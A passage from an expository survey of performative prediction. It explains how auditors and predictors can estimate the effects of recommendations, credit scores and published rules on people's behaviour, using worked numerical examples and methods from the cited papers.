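Cheng and colleagues tested a case closer to the intended use, a simulated recommender with one simulated user. The user rated an item one point higher, up to a maximum of 5, if any of the last three recommendations had been on the same topic. When the recommender chose at random, the user's average rating for one topic should have been about 4.6. Adjusting for only one past rating gave 4.58, while adjusting for three, which matched the user's memory, left some comparisons undefined after 751 rounds. In this case the wrong assumption about memory gave a better answer than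 the right one, but the researchers had written the user's responses themselves.

### Recommendations or lasting habits

The method depends on the platform using information about the past that no longer directly affects viewers' behaviour. In the example, week-1 viewing affects week-3 viewing only through what happened in week 2. If an interest in cooking lasts from week 1 to week 3, a person who became interested in week 1 might watch more in week 3 because of that interest alone.

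Under a fixed rule, the auditor cannot tell these explanations apart. The platform computes its recommendations from past viewing, so one can replace u in the viewers' equation with the viewing that produced it. The result is

x_t = 0.74x_{t−1} + 0.12x_{t−2} + 0.06x_{t−3} + 0.03x_{t−4} + … + ξ_t,

with each later coefficient half the one before. This describes viewers whose habits fade gradually and who ignore recommendations completely. It fits every record exactly as well as the true model does.

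Gustavsson and colleagues show more generally that if a fixed linear rule without noise controls a process, data from the process cannot confirm that the assumed memory length was right. Allowing for longer memory doesn't solve the problem. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, in *Informative data*, prove for a standard class of linear models with one action that the controller's rule must look back far enough for the data to be informative. In the viewing example, the platform's rule must use at least as many past actions, or at least as many earlier weeks of viewing, as viewers' behaviour depends on. A platform that carries over one week of recommendations meets this condition when viewers' memory is one week long, but not when it is two.

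The auditor therefore needs other evidence about memory, and experiments on the radio service Pandora suggest that memory can be long. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that randomly assigned listeners to different amounts of advertising. According to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), it covered almost 35 million people for 21 months and found three times the sensitivity to advertising that a month-long experiment would have. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in another Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users, the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise.

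A slow response can be consistent with the model. In the example, permanently raising recommendations by one unit adds 0.3 to viewing after one week, 0.45 after two and 0.6 eventually, because habit carries part of each week's increase into the next. But for such a response to take a year, A would have to be about 0.94 or more. The eventual effect would then be at least 17 times the one-week effect, and a small error in A would greatly change the estimate of it. An auditor who measured only the one-week effect would learn little about the platform's effect on people over a year.

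Cheng and colleagues reply that assuming short memory can be a useful approximation even when the assumption is false. They simulated 256 users whose behaviour also depended directly on an older period. When the older influences were no stronger than the recent ones, the two-stage regression had smaller errors than a method that adjusted for the whole recorded history, as long as there were at least eight measures each of behaviour and action. When the older influences were at least ten times as strong, the regression needed about 77 measures of each to have smaller errors. But outperforming a method that has too little data is weak evidence of accuracy, and an auditor of a real platform wouldn't know how strong the older influences were.

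### Are the shocks really independent?

Suppose the first shock came from a cooking series that releases an episode every other week, and the series also adds 0.1 to the same viewer's viewing in week 3. The remainder x₃ − 0.74x₂ is then 0.22 instead of 0.12. The estimate of B rises from 0.3 to 0.55 because it includes the series' effect on viewing as if it were the platform's.

A hidden common cause creates a similar problem. For example, the platform may know that a popular series is about to return and recommend it in advance, so recommendations and viewing rise together for a reason missing from the auditor's records. Cheng and colleagues can relax full independence for the two-shock result, requiring only that the average shock in the week of interest be the same whatever the previous week's viewing and recommendations were. The alternate-week series and the advance promotion both violate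 even this weaker condition.

Outsiders can sometimes screen for such problems. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated how many product views Amazon's recommendations cause. They searched the browsing logs of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them for products whose visits suddenly rose to at least five times their usual level. The event that causes such a surge can also increase interest in the recommended products. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, for example, viewers may have looked for the older books that Amazon listed beside it.

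The researchers therefore checked direct visits to the recommended products, such as visits from searches. They kept a surge only if these visits had varied over the previous week by no more than 30% of the surge's size. This left 4,314 of 4,774 surges.

Suppose a product normally gets 20 visits a day and 2.4 clicks on its recommendations. During a surge it gets 220 visits and 8.4 clicks. The 200 extra visits brought six extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 20 visits would cause 0.6 clicks, a quarter of the 2.4 observed. Sharma and colleagues found similar proportions in real data and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway, for instance through a search. This figure assumes people who arrive in a surge respond to recommendations the same way ordinary shoppers do. If they browse less, recommendations cause more than a quarter of the usual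 clicks.

A year later the same researchers turned the screening into a formal test. *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) divides visits to a recommended product into those that came through the recommendation and those that came directly. If direct visits are statistically independent of traffic to the page showing the recommendation, the researchers conclude that no hidden cause drives both that traffic and the clicks. With this test, they estimated that 50% to 80% of recommendation traffic would have occurred anyway, depending on the type of product. The test works only if every hidden cause that affects clicks also affects direct visits. It also needs enough data, because with few visits it can miss a real dependence.

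The auditor of a video site could also check whether searches for cooking videos rose when recommendations of them did. If searches rose, something other than the recommendations may have increased interest in cooking. If searches stayed flat, a hidden cause would be less likely, as long as people who want cooking videos sometimes search for them.

### Additive effects and changing habits

Separability, the assumption that effects are additive, is easier to check. With two shocks and enough data, the auditor can compare recommendations separately among heavy and light viewers and see whether the effects differ. If they do, averaging the comparisons over all viewers still gives the average effect. The two-stage regression might not, because it assumes B is the same for everyone.

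The model also assumes that its functions stay the same from week to week. If a school holiday raises A from 0.5 to 0.6 in week 3, people with a week-1 shock of 1 and no later shocks will have a remainder of 0.194 instead of 0.12, and the estimate of B will be 0.485. An auditor could check for such changes by repeating the analysis in other weeks, though similar estimates would not rule out a problem present in every week, such as long memory.

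A change in the platform's own rule is less harmful. If C rises from 0.8 to 0.9 after week 1, the remainders become 0.4 + 0.1x₂ and 0.12 + 0.03x₂, and their ratio is still 0.3. Such a change can even make the effect identifiable when D = 0, where recommendations would otherwise always be 0.8 times viewing. Gustavsson and colleagues note that switching between two settings of the regulator makes their example identifiable, so even a platform without memory could learn its effect by deliberately changing its model.

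## Learning from a series of deployed models

Replacing a model varies the predictions in a way that a single fixed formula cannot. When the bank raised all its applicants' scores from 0.2 to 0.3, the default rate rose from 30% to 35%, which implies a slope of 0.5 if nothing else changed.

The comparison also works when scores depend on features. In the example where Y = 0.5x + 0.3ŷ, the bank deployed f(x) = x and could learn only that a + b = 0.8, where a is the weight on debts and b is the weight on the score. If it now deploys f(x) = 0.5x, the average outcome becomes 0.65x, which gives a second equation, a + 0.5b = 0.65. The only solution to both equations is a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. Borrowers with the same debts have now received different scores from the two models, so the pooled files have some of the overlap that each period's files lacked.

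Both calculations fail if something else changed at the same time. Suppose a recession raises the default rate by 2 percentage points between the period when the bank uses a score of 0.2 and the period when it uses 0.3. The bank sees 37% instead of 35% and calculates a slope of 0.07/0.1 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. More data would reduce the standard error, from about 0.07 with 10,000 loans at each score to below 0.01 with a million, but the estimate would still centre on 0.7. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that data can drift for many reasons, while the basic theory covers only the drift that a deployment causes. They leave combining this drift with drift from other causes to future work.

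A concurrent comparison group solves this problem. If the bank keeps a random set of applicants at 0.2 during the second period, the recession raises their default rate to 32%. The gap between 37% and 32% gives the correct slope of 0.5. A bank that cannot treat applicants differently could return to 0.2 for a third period. If the background rate climbs by 2 percentage points each period, 34% default in the third period, and the average default rate for the two periods at 0.2 is again 32%. Averaging corrects for a steady trend but not for a sudden shock.

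A comparison group can still be misleading if there is interference, as there was among the drivers on the two roads. Deploying one model to everyone and then replacing it with another captures these effects, but background changes can then distort the comparison. Randomly assigning models to whole cities would deal with both problems.

### Following the slope

A real model has many parameters, and the predictor usually wants to improve the model as well as measure its influence on the data. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) proposed performative gradient descent, which does both at once. Ordinary gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data. The performative version also accounts for how changing the parameters changes the data.

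In the bank's example, the expected squared error is M(1 − M) + (M − ŷ)², where M is the default rate. Its slope as the score changes is

2(ŷ − M) + (1 − 2ŷ) · dM/dŷ.

At a score of 0.3, where M = 0.35, the first term is −0.1. Retraining considers only this term, so it raises the score. The second term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which makes the total +0.1, so lowering the score would reduce the error. The bank can calculate everything in this formula from its current loans except dM/dŷ, which it can estimate from the difference between its last two deployments.

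When the model has more parameters, the method starts with several rounds of ordinary gradient descent. It then compares how the parameters changed over those rounds with how some summary of the data, such as the average, changed. Izzo and colleagues require at least as many of these past changes as the model has parameters. A simple model with one parameter for each of the 40-odd features in Wisconsin's dropout system, retrained once a year, would need more than 40 years of deployments before its first step that accounts for the effect of its predictions.

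The size of each step matters too. Suppose the bank knows each default rate to within e, and K is the most that the slope of the response can change per unit of score. If the two scores differ by h, the error in the estimated slope is at most

2e/h + Kh/2.

The first part of the error comes from noise and grows as the step shrinks. The second comes from treating a curve as a straight line and grows with the step. With e = 0.01 and K = 1, the error can be as large as 1.01 for a step of 0.02, 0.20 for a step of 0.2, and 0.43 for a step of 0.8. In performative gradient descent, the steps shrink as the model approaches the optimum, so noise eventually dominates the estimate. The paper's theory suggests that progress stops after a number of rounds proportional to e^(−4/5), so measuring the data ten times as precisely would allow only about six times as many useful rounds.

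Izzo and colleagues assume that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as bell curves with a fixed spread, and that changing the model shifts only the distribution's position, and does so smoothly. In one of their simulations, a seller sets prices for five goods, and customers buy less as prices rise, following straight-line demand curves that the researchers chose. Retraining treats demand as fixed, so it sets every price at the permitted maximum. Performative gradient descent found the prices that brought in the most revenue.

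The convergence proof also assumes that performative risk is convex, so the method cannot stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. A convex loss does not guarantee that performative risk is convex. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that, under a further condition on how the data shift, performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit below which retraining converges. Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. In the paper's example, every data point z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ approaches zero. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.

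### Fitting the whole response first

Miller and colleagues first estimate how a model's parameters shift the data, then use that estimate to choose a better model. They assume that each data point equals a base value plus a shift proportional to the parameters, z = z₀ + μθ, where the matrix μ is unknown. The predictor deploys a series of randomly drawn models, records one data point under each and estimates μ by least squares. It then deploys a model with every parameter at zero to collect base values. By adding the estimated shift to each base value, it simulates the data that any candidate model would produce, and it picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on its simulated data.

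The two-stage method needs far less data than searching by trial and error. With d parameters, it takes on the order of d/Δ data points to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, while general methods that observe only the loss take d²/Δ². For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 data points instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constants. In a credit-scoring simulation, the two-stage method needed a few thousand data points, while the general method had not finished after a million. But the simulated applicants changed their features exactly as the two-stage method assumes. If the true response is curved, the method will have an error that more data cannot remove.

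The comparison is also based on the number of data points rather than the number of deployments. In the published algorithm, every data point in the first stage comes from a different model, so collecting a thousand points requires deploying a thousand models. A bank that collects many loans under each model could use far fewer models. A linear response to d parameters has one slope per parameter and a base value, so d + 1 well-chosen models are enough in principle.

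Of the approaches in this section, this one comes closest to measuring a performative effect for its own sake, because μ describes how any change to the model shifts the data. The predictor can use μ for aims other than accuracy. For example, Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender add a penalty for defaults to its loss. This penalty would have no effect under retraining, because each round treats the default rate as fixed.

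### Ruling out models that nobody has tried

A predictor that doesn't know how the data respond to its predictions can still put an upper bound on how far the data could move. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats the choice of model as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide their plays between trying new machines and using the best so far. A bank learns much more from deploying a model than the gambler, who sees only what the chosen machine paid, because the bank sees every loan and can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same loans.

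Let θ be a model that the bank has deployed and θ′ one that it has not. The bank can calculate Risk(θ′, D(θ)), the loss of the new model on the old model's data. It wants Risk(θ′, D(θ′)), the loss on the new model's own data. By the definition of sensitivity, the two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then

Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − Lε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + Lε‖θ − θ′‖.

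Each deployed model gives such a pair of limits, and the bank keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper one. Jagadeesan and colleagues call these performative confidence bounds. The bank can discard any candidate whose lower limit exceeds another model's upper limit, because that candidate cannot be the optimum.

Suppose the bank has tried only a score of 0.2, with 30% defaulting, and knows that ε is at most 0.5. A score of 1 would have had an average squared error of 0.70 on those loans, because 70% of the borrowers repaid. Raising the score by 0.8 could change the default rate by at most 0.4, and whether a borrower defaults changes the squared error by at most 1. A score of 1 therefore has a performative risk of at least 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The deployed score has a performative risk of 0.22, so the bank can reject a score of 1 without charging anyone the interest rate that goes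 with it. The bank can reject every score above 0.9 by the same calculation.

A standard bandit method would use only the figure of 0.22. It would have to allow for changes in both the score's fit and the data, which together could change the loss by up to 2.5 per unit of score. Its lower limit for a score of 1 would be 0.22 − 2.0 = −1.78, which is too low to rule anything out. The two methods differ most when predictions have no effect. The bank can then learn from one deployment how every model would perform, apart from sampling error, whereas with the standard method it would still have to try them.

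In each phase, the full algorithm spreads trial models across the remaining candidates, deploys them in random order and discards any candidates that the new data rule out, including trial models not yet deployed. For the next phase, it halves the permitted error and spaces the trial models more closely. Neither the loss nor the performative risk has to be convex, but the data must respond gradually to changes in the model. If the bank gave everyone the same score and raised the interest rate abruptly at a cut-off, no finite ε would describe the response.

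Jagadeesan and colleagues measure cost by regret, the performative risk of each deployed model minus that of the optimum, added up over T deployments. Ignoring logarithms, regret grows no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which describes how much of the parameter space contains nearly optimal models. It is at most the number of parameters and can be much smaller if one model is clearly best. Halving the corresponding bound on the final model's excess risk takes 2^(d+2) times as many deployments, which is 8 times for d = 1 and 4,096 times for d = 10.

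| Method | What it assumes | How the cost grows with the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Izzo and colleagues | Data from a known family that shifts smoothly; convex performative risk | At least one past difference per parameter before the first full step |
| Miller and colleagues | Data shift in proportion to the parameters | Data needed grow in proportion |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Data shift by at most ε per unit change in the model, with ε known | Deployments can grow exponentially |

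The last method requires a value for ε, which is awkward for a predictor trying to discover its own influence because ε is itself a limit on that influence. If the bank wrongly assumed that ε was 0.3, it would calculate that a score of 0 has a risk of at least 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 and discard it, although 0 is the optimum, with a true risk of 0.20. Assuming too large a value is safe, but the bank can then rule out very little. Because the algorithm is designed to find a good model, it may also discard large parts of the range without measuring how people would have responded there.

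### When people adjust slowly

All three methods assume that the data depend only on the current model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, point out that a population may take time to adapt, so the data also depend on the population's state before the deployment. For example, a borrower facing a higher interest rate might draw on savings for a year before missing a payment.

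Suppose that each quarter the default rate moves only 40% of the way towards its long-run level of 0.2 + 0.5ŷ. After using a score of 0.2 for years, the bank tries 0.4 for one quarter and 0.3 for the next.

| Quarter | Score | Long-run default rate at that score | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.2 | 30% | 30% |
| First | 0.4 | 40% | 34% |
| Second | 0.3 | 35% | 34.4% |

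Comparing the first two rows gives a slope of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, less than half the true long-run effect. Between the last two rows, defaults rose even though the score fell, because borrowers were still adjusting to the score of 0.4. The bank would wrongly conclude that lower scores cause more defaults, and a method that takes its next step from such a comparison would move in the wrong direction.

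The bank could wait until most of the adjustment is over, since only about 8% of it remains after five quarters at a new score. But a longer wait leaves more time for other changes to affect defaults. If the background default rate rose by one percentage point a quarter, it would add five points over those five quarters, as much as the whole effect of raising the score by 0.1. The bank could measure this rise in a comparison group that stayed on the old score throughout, and subtract it.

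Alternatively, the bank can include the delay in its model. In this example the default rate r follows

r_t = 0.6r_{t−1} + 0.2ŷ_t + 0.08.

The three rows of the table are enough to solve for the three coefficients, given that the rate had been steady at 30% beforehand. The long-run effect is then 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This is correct if the delay really has this form, even though the same records seemed to show a reversed effect. If borrowers instead overreacted at first and then settled down, we would need a different equation, and we could not detect the mistake from three quarters of data. Izzo and colleagues extended performative gradient descent to populations that adapt gradually and proved that it converges under their assumptions. In their simulations it did much better than methods that assume an immediate response.

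### Confidence regions for retrained models

Most early work on performative prediction studied whether a sequence of models converges, without addressing how certain the result is. Xiang Li and colleagues addressed this uncertainty at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended their work. The main difficulty is that errors carry over from one model to the next. If a bank deploys a score that is slightly too high, the score raises defaults, which raise the next estimate.

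Let V_t be the variance of the estimate after t rounds, σ² the variance from sampling in one round, and g the amount by which the next model changes per unit change in the deployed one. For a model with one parameter,

V_{t+1} = g²V_t + σ².

In the bank's example, g is 0.5. After many rounds the variance approaches σ²/(1 − 0.25), so the standard error is about 15% larger than it would be from the latest round's sampling error alone. With 2,000 loans a round and a score near the stable value of 0.4, the standard error is 0.0126 instead of 0.011. A nominal 95% interval that ignored the inherited error would contain the true value about 91% of the time.

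Gao and colleagues construct one region for the model that retraining would have reached after t rounds from the same starting point if every round had supplied unlimited data, and another for the stable model. The second region has an added margin for the distance that retraining still has to cover, and calculating that margin requires an upper limit on ε.

In 10,000 tests in a simulated lending market with strong feedback (g was about 0.57), intervals that ignored inherited error contained the first quantity 88.8% of the time, and the corrected intervals contained it 94.7% of the time. An ordinary 95% interval from a single round of training contained the stable model only 4.4% of the time, because it described the first retrained model, which differed from the stable one. In three settings with weaker feedback, the correction for inherited error made almost no difference. One was a language-model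 system that learned when to answer questions in a fast or a slow mode. Its earlier choices determined which answers it could learn from, but g was only about 0.07.

A narrow confidence region for a stable model does not show how strongly predictions affect people. In an example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, but their standard deviation is ε times the forecast. With squared loss, the stable forecast is 10 for every value of ε, while the performative optimum is 10/(1 + ε²). The optimum is therefore 10 if ε = 0, when the forecast has no effect, and 5 if ε = 1. With enough data, the forecaster could narrow the interval for the stable forecast to between 9.99 and 10.01 in either case, but could not tell from the outcomes observed at a forecast of 10 whether the forecast had caused their spread.

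The quantity g is more informative. When the response is unknown, Gao and colleagues estimate g by also deploying a slightly altered model for each parameter in every round and comparing the resulting data. But g describes how retraining responds, which can differ from how people respond. In their simulated lending market, the feedback is strong because higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. The default rate among borrowers with the same risk never changes, so no score makes any borrower more likely to default.

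Confidence regions for a performative optimum require stronger assumptions. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) derive them by fitting an assumed model of the response and optimising against it. The regions then cover the optimum under the best-fitting version of that model, which may differ from the true optimum. They also consider several banks whose models affect one another's applicants. In that setting, a bank that looks only at its own deployments could mistake the effect of a competitor's new model for the effect of its own.

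### Small steps and large ones

With the same number of loans, a small change in the score causes fewer defaults than a large one but gives a less precise estimate of the slope. Suppose the bank lends to 10,000 people at a score of 0.2 and 10,000 at a higher score. If the higher score is 0.3, the slope has a standard error of about 0.07 and the experiment causes about 500 extra defaults. If the higher score is 0.22, there are only 100 extra defaults, but the standard error is 0.33, so the bank could not tell a slope of 0.5 from zero. To match the precision of the larger step, the bank would need about 240,000 loans at each score, which would cause about 2,400 extra defaults.

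For a given precision, the smaller step does more harm in total, but it raises each borrower's risk by one percentage point instead of five. It may still be the better choice if the bank fears a sudden jump in defaults somewhere above 0.2, since a small first step would expose fewer people to it. A bank that makes frequent small updates anyway can also combine the results of many of them, if it has a comparison group to account for everything else that changed.

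As in a randomised experiment, the bank can protect borrowers by only lowering scores. Lowering the score from 0.2 to 0.1 would measure the slope about as precisely as raising it to 0.3, and would prevent 500 defaults instead of causing them. If the response is curved, however, a slope measured below 0.2 may not hold above it.

The published methods take little account of who is harmed by the models deployed during learning. Miller and colleagues draw their first models at random, which in lending would mean charging some people unjustifiable interest rates. Jagadeesan and colleagues avoid many bad models, but their algorithm may deploy a poor one to learn about better ones nearby. It also evaluates models only by the loss that the predictor chose, which may reward making defaults predictable rather than rare. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods from safe reinforcement learning,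 which restrict what a system may try while it learns. A bank could start simply, by setting a maximum default rate for each trial group and ending the trial if defaults exceed it.

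## What partial assumptions about behaviour add

A bank can avoid deploying many bad models if it assumes something about why people respond to its scores. The strongest assumption is that applicants know the scoring rule and do whatever benefits them most, so the bank can calculate their response in advance. Other approaches assume less, such as only the general form of the response, and estimate the rest from data. Much of this work concerns people who change their features to get a better prediction, which outcome performativity excludes.

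### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other may then change their features at a cost. A person with features x picks the new features x′ that maximise

γ · f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts someone with features x′ and 0 otherwise, γ is what acceptance is worth to the person, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing from x to x′.

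Suppose a bank gives a cheap loan to anyone with a credit score of at least 620. The loan is worth $300 to each applicant, and each extra point of score costs an applicant $10. Someone at 600 spends $200 to reach 620 and gains $100 overall. Someone at 580 would have to spend $400, so they keep their old score. Points above 620 bring no further benefit, so nobody pays for them. Everyone who started between 590 and 620 ends up at 620, and everyone else's score stays the same.

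The bank needs only the old scores and these two dollar figures to work out what would happen under any cut-off. Suppose applicants who started at 620 or above are more likely than not to repay, the rest are not, and buying points does not change anyone's chance of repaying. Since applicants can raise their scores by at most 30 points, the bank can set the cut-off at 650 and accept exactly those who started at 620 or above, without running an experiment.

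In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could respond to it, where guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier trained to account for these responses, using the correct costs of responding, reached about 80%.

The assumed costs have to be right. If a point really costs $15, applicants climb at most 20 points, and a cut-off of 650 turns away good applicants who started between 620 and 630. If it costs $5, the same cut-off admits applicants who started as low as 590. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) describes a case with two possible cost functions, each of which allows a perfect classifier. Any classifier that is perfect under one function makes errors under the other, and in one of these two cases it misclassifies nearly everyone.

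### Three objections to perfectly rational applicants

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this model is a poor guide to real behaviour. In 2003, American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans. The model predicts a crowd at exactly 620 and nobody just below, but the distribution of scores that year looked smooth. Letting costs vary between people does not fix the prediction, because it changes which people raise their scores, but they still stop at exactly 620.

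The credit data are weaker evidence than they seem. Lenders also used other information and other cut-offs, as the paper acknowledges, and the rational model predicts a smooth distribution if the loan isn't worth the effort or expense of raising a score. New York's school exams are better evidence. Test scores used to jump at the pass mark because teachers, who knew the mark and controlled the grading, raised scores that fell just short. After grading reforms in 2012 the jump disappeared, although students still had good reason to pass. The rational model seems to fit people with full information and full control, which few applicants have.

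The second objection concerns retraining. Suppose scores are evenly spread and the chance of repayment rises steadily with the original score, passing 50% at 620. If all applicants are strategic, any cut-off from 635 to 650 is stable. Now suppose 10% of them never change their scores. At a cut-off of 640, only these non-strategic applicants still have scores between 620 and 640. Most of them would repay, so the bank lowers the cut-off to 620. Strategic applicants with lower original scores then raise their scores to 620. Most of them would default, so the bank raises the cut-off slightly, and strategic applicants raise their scores to meet it. This continues until the cut-off is near 635, where enough of the applicants who raised their scores would repay for the bank to accept them, and the bank lowers the cut-off to 620 again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in a one-feature setting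 like this one, no cut-off is stable if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, is non-strategic and the rest are perfectly strategic.

Their third objection is that the model leads to rules that are hard on people. In the example, the most accurate cut-off is 650 if everyone is strategic, 635 if half are, and 620 if nobody is. At 650, a good applicant who started at 620 has to spend $300 to get the loan, which is all the loan is worth to them. At 635 they spend $150. The paper compares all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses out when the cut-off falls. Under mild conditions, the perfectly rational model gives the highest optimal cut-off. It therefore gives the highest "social burden", the average cost to qualified people of being accepted.

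Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should not pick the plausible model that harms people most. This is a moral argument and does not show that the model is false. If all applicants really were strategic, a cut-off of 635 would let in everyone who started between 605 and 620.

### People who misjudge the rule

Their alternative, noisy response, keeps the costs and benefits but assumes that each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. In the example, each applicant acts as if the cut-off were 620 plus a random error with standard deviation σ. An applicant with a score of 600 who believes the cut-off is 610 spends $100 to reach it and is still refused. One who believes it is 625 raises their score more than necessary, and one who believes it is 635 doesn't try, because reaching it would cost $350, which is more than the loan is worth.

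These errors spread out the crowd at the cut-off and fill the gap below it. Small changes to the rule then cause small changes in the data, and at least a locally stable rule exists even if some people never respond. The best cut-off is also lower than under perfect rationality, at least when costs rise in proportion to distance. As σ approaches zero, the model becomes the rational one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating σ by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, which would not require deploying a classifier. Their guarantee against errors in σ is loose, however. With one feature, the extra error rate is at most

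√(|σ² − s²| / min(σ², s²)),

where s is the estimate. If σ is 10 points and the bank estimates 11, the limit is 46 percentage points. The actual loss is probably far smaller, but the theorem does not show that.

### Measuring what it costs people to change

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured these costs in a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders often set credit limits from data on how people use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use and paid weekly rewards, and recruited 1,557 people around Nairobi to use it. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to predictions of characteristics such as income.

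They assumed that people pay a quadratic cost for departing from their usual behaviour. If someone normally sends x₀ texts a week and a rule pays β for each text, they choose x to maximise βx − ½c(x − x₀)². The solution is

x = x₀ + β/c,

so the change in behaviour under a known payment reveals the cost c. Each week the researchers randomly assigned people either to a control group or to a reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent, up to a limit. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours added only half a person. Texts were cheaper to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages cheaper than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of "gaming ability" found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th.

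Accounting for these costs changed the scoring rule. A standard model for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. With the estimated c of 0.035, a typical person who knew about the deduction would send 11 fewer texts a week. The "strategy-robust" rule, which chooses its weights to be accurate after people respond, deducted only 0.107 cents, so the same person would send about three fewer.

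In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and showed the formula to some of them. The table gives the typical prediction error across three targets: income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| People did not see the rule | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| People saw the rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |
| Error the cost model had forecast for people who saw the rule | $4.34 | $3.85 |

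Among people who saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. The cost model correctly predicted which rule would do better but was less accurate about the size of the errors. It underestimated both errors in the pooled results, and for income alone it predicted an error of $4.66 under the standard rule when the actual error was $3.87. The comparison uses fewer than 500 person-weeks of data. People who saw an income rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the incentives would suggest, but neither change was clearly different from zero. People who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, contrary to the incentives.

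Björkegren and colleagues admit that many organisations could not run such an experiment. As a cheaper substitute, they asked 177 people, from economists to online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The costs of manipulation implied by these guesses were too low, but they had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

The experiment shows how a rule changes people's features. It was not designed to show an effect on outcomes, since sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, and the method explicitly excludes behaviour that changes the predicted outcome.

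### Using changes in the published rule

Some responses do change outcomes. A student who studies harder because a university rewards good school grades may also do better at university. But students from richer families may get better grades at both school and university for other reasons, so comparing students can overstate the effect of studying.

In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) separate the two by using changes in the admission rule as an instrument. An instrument is something that changes the features, affects the outcome only through those features, and is unrelated to people's backgrounds. A university could meet these conditions by randomly varying its published formula from one applicant to the next.

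Suppose the university raises the weight on school grades by one unit. Applicants study more, their average school grade rises by 0.2, and their average university grade later rises by 0.1. Since the rule can affect university grades only through school grades, each point of school grade must add 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to the university grade. Family background does not distort this figure, because applicants under the two formulas had the same mix of backgrounds.

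With several features, the analyst regresses the features on the rule's weights to get a matrix Ω, and regresses outcomes on the same weights to get a vector λ. The effects of the features are then Ω⁻¹λ. For a predictor studying its own influence, λ may be more useful, because it measures how changing the published rule affects average outcomes.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on artificial data modelled on the records of 1,000 real students. In these data, school grades affected university grades, but scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, did not. Ordinary regression gave a false estimate that 100 extra SAT points would raise a student's university grade by about 0.05. The instrumental method's estimates approached the true effects, with errors that shrank roughly as 1/√T for T applicants. When the university randomises its weights, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/(v√T),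 where v is the variance of each weight. If the variance is halved, the university needs four times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

The method assumes that applicants know the formula, respond to it rationally at a quadratic cost of effort, and have time to do so before they apply. It also assumes that the features affect outcomes linearly and that the university sees every applicant's later grades, whereas a real university sees grades only for the students it admits. A university could use past changes of formula instead of randomising, but if it raised the weight on SAT scores in a year when richer students began to apply, the formula would be related to applicants' backgrounds.

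### Wrong models that still help

All these models of behaviour are simplifications, but even an inaccurate one can greatly reduce error. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show standard methods failing, ordinary regression had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 1.9 with the right costs, and 10.8 with costs set to double their true values and all interactions between behaviours ignored.

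Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, give a general account of when a wrong model is good enough. As in the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, the predictor fits an assumed form of the distribution map to data from varied models, then picks the best model under the fitted map. Let B be the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best-fitting map of the assumed form. Let S be the largest gap caused by having only n data points to fit it. Then

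excess risk ≤ 2(B + S).

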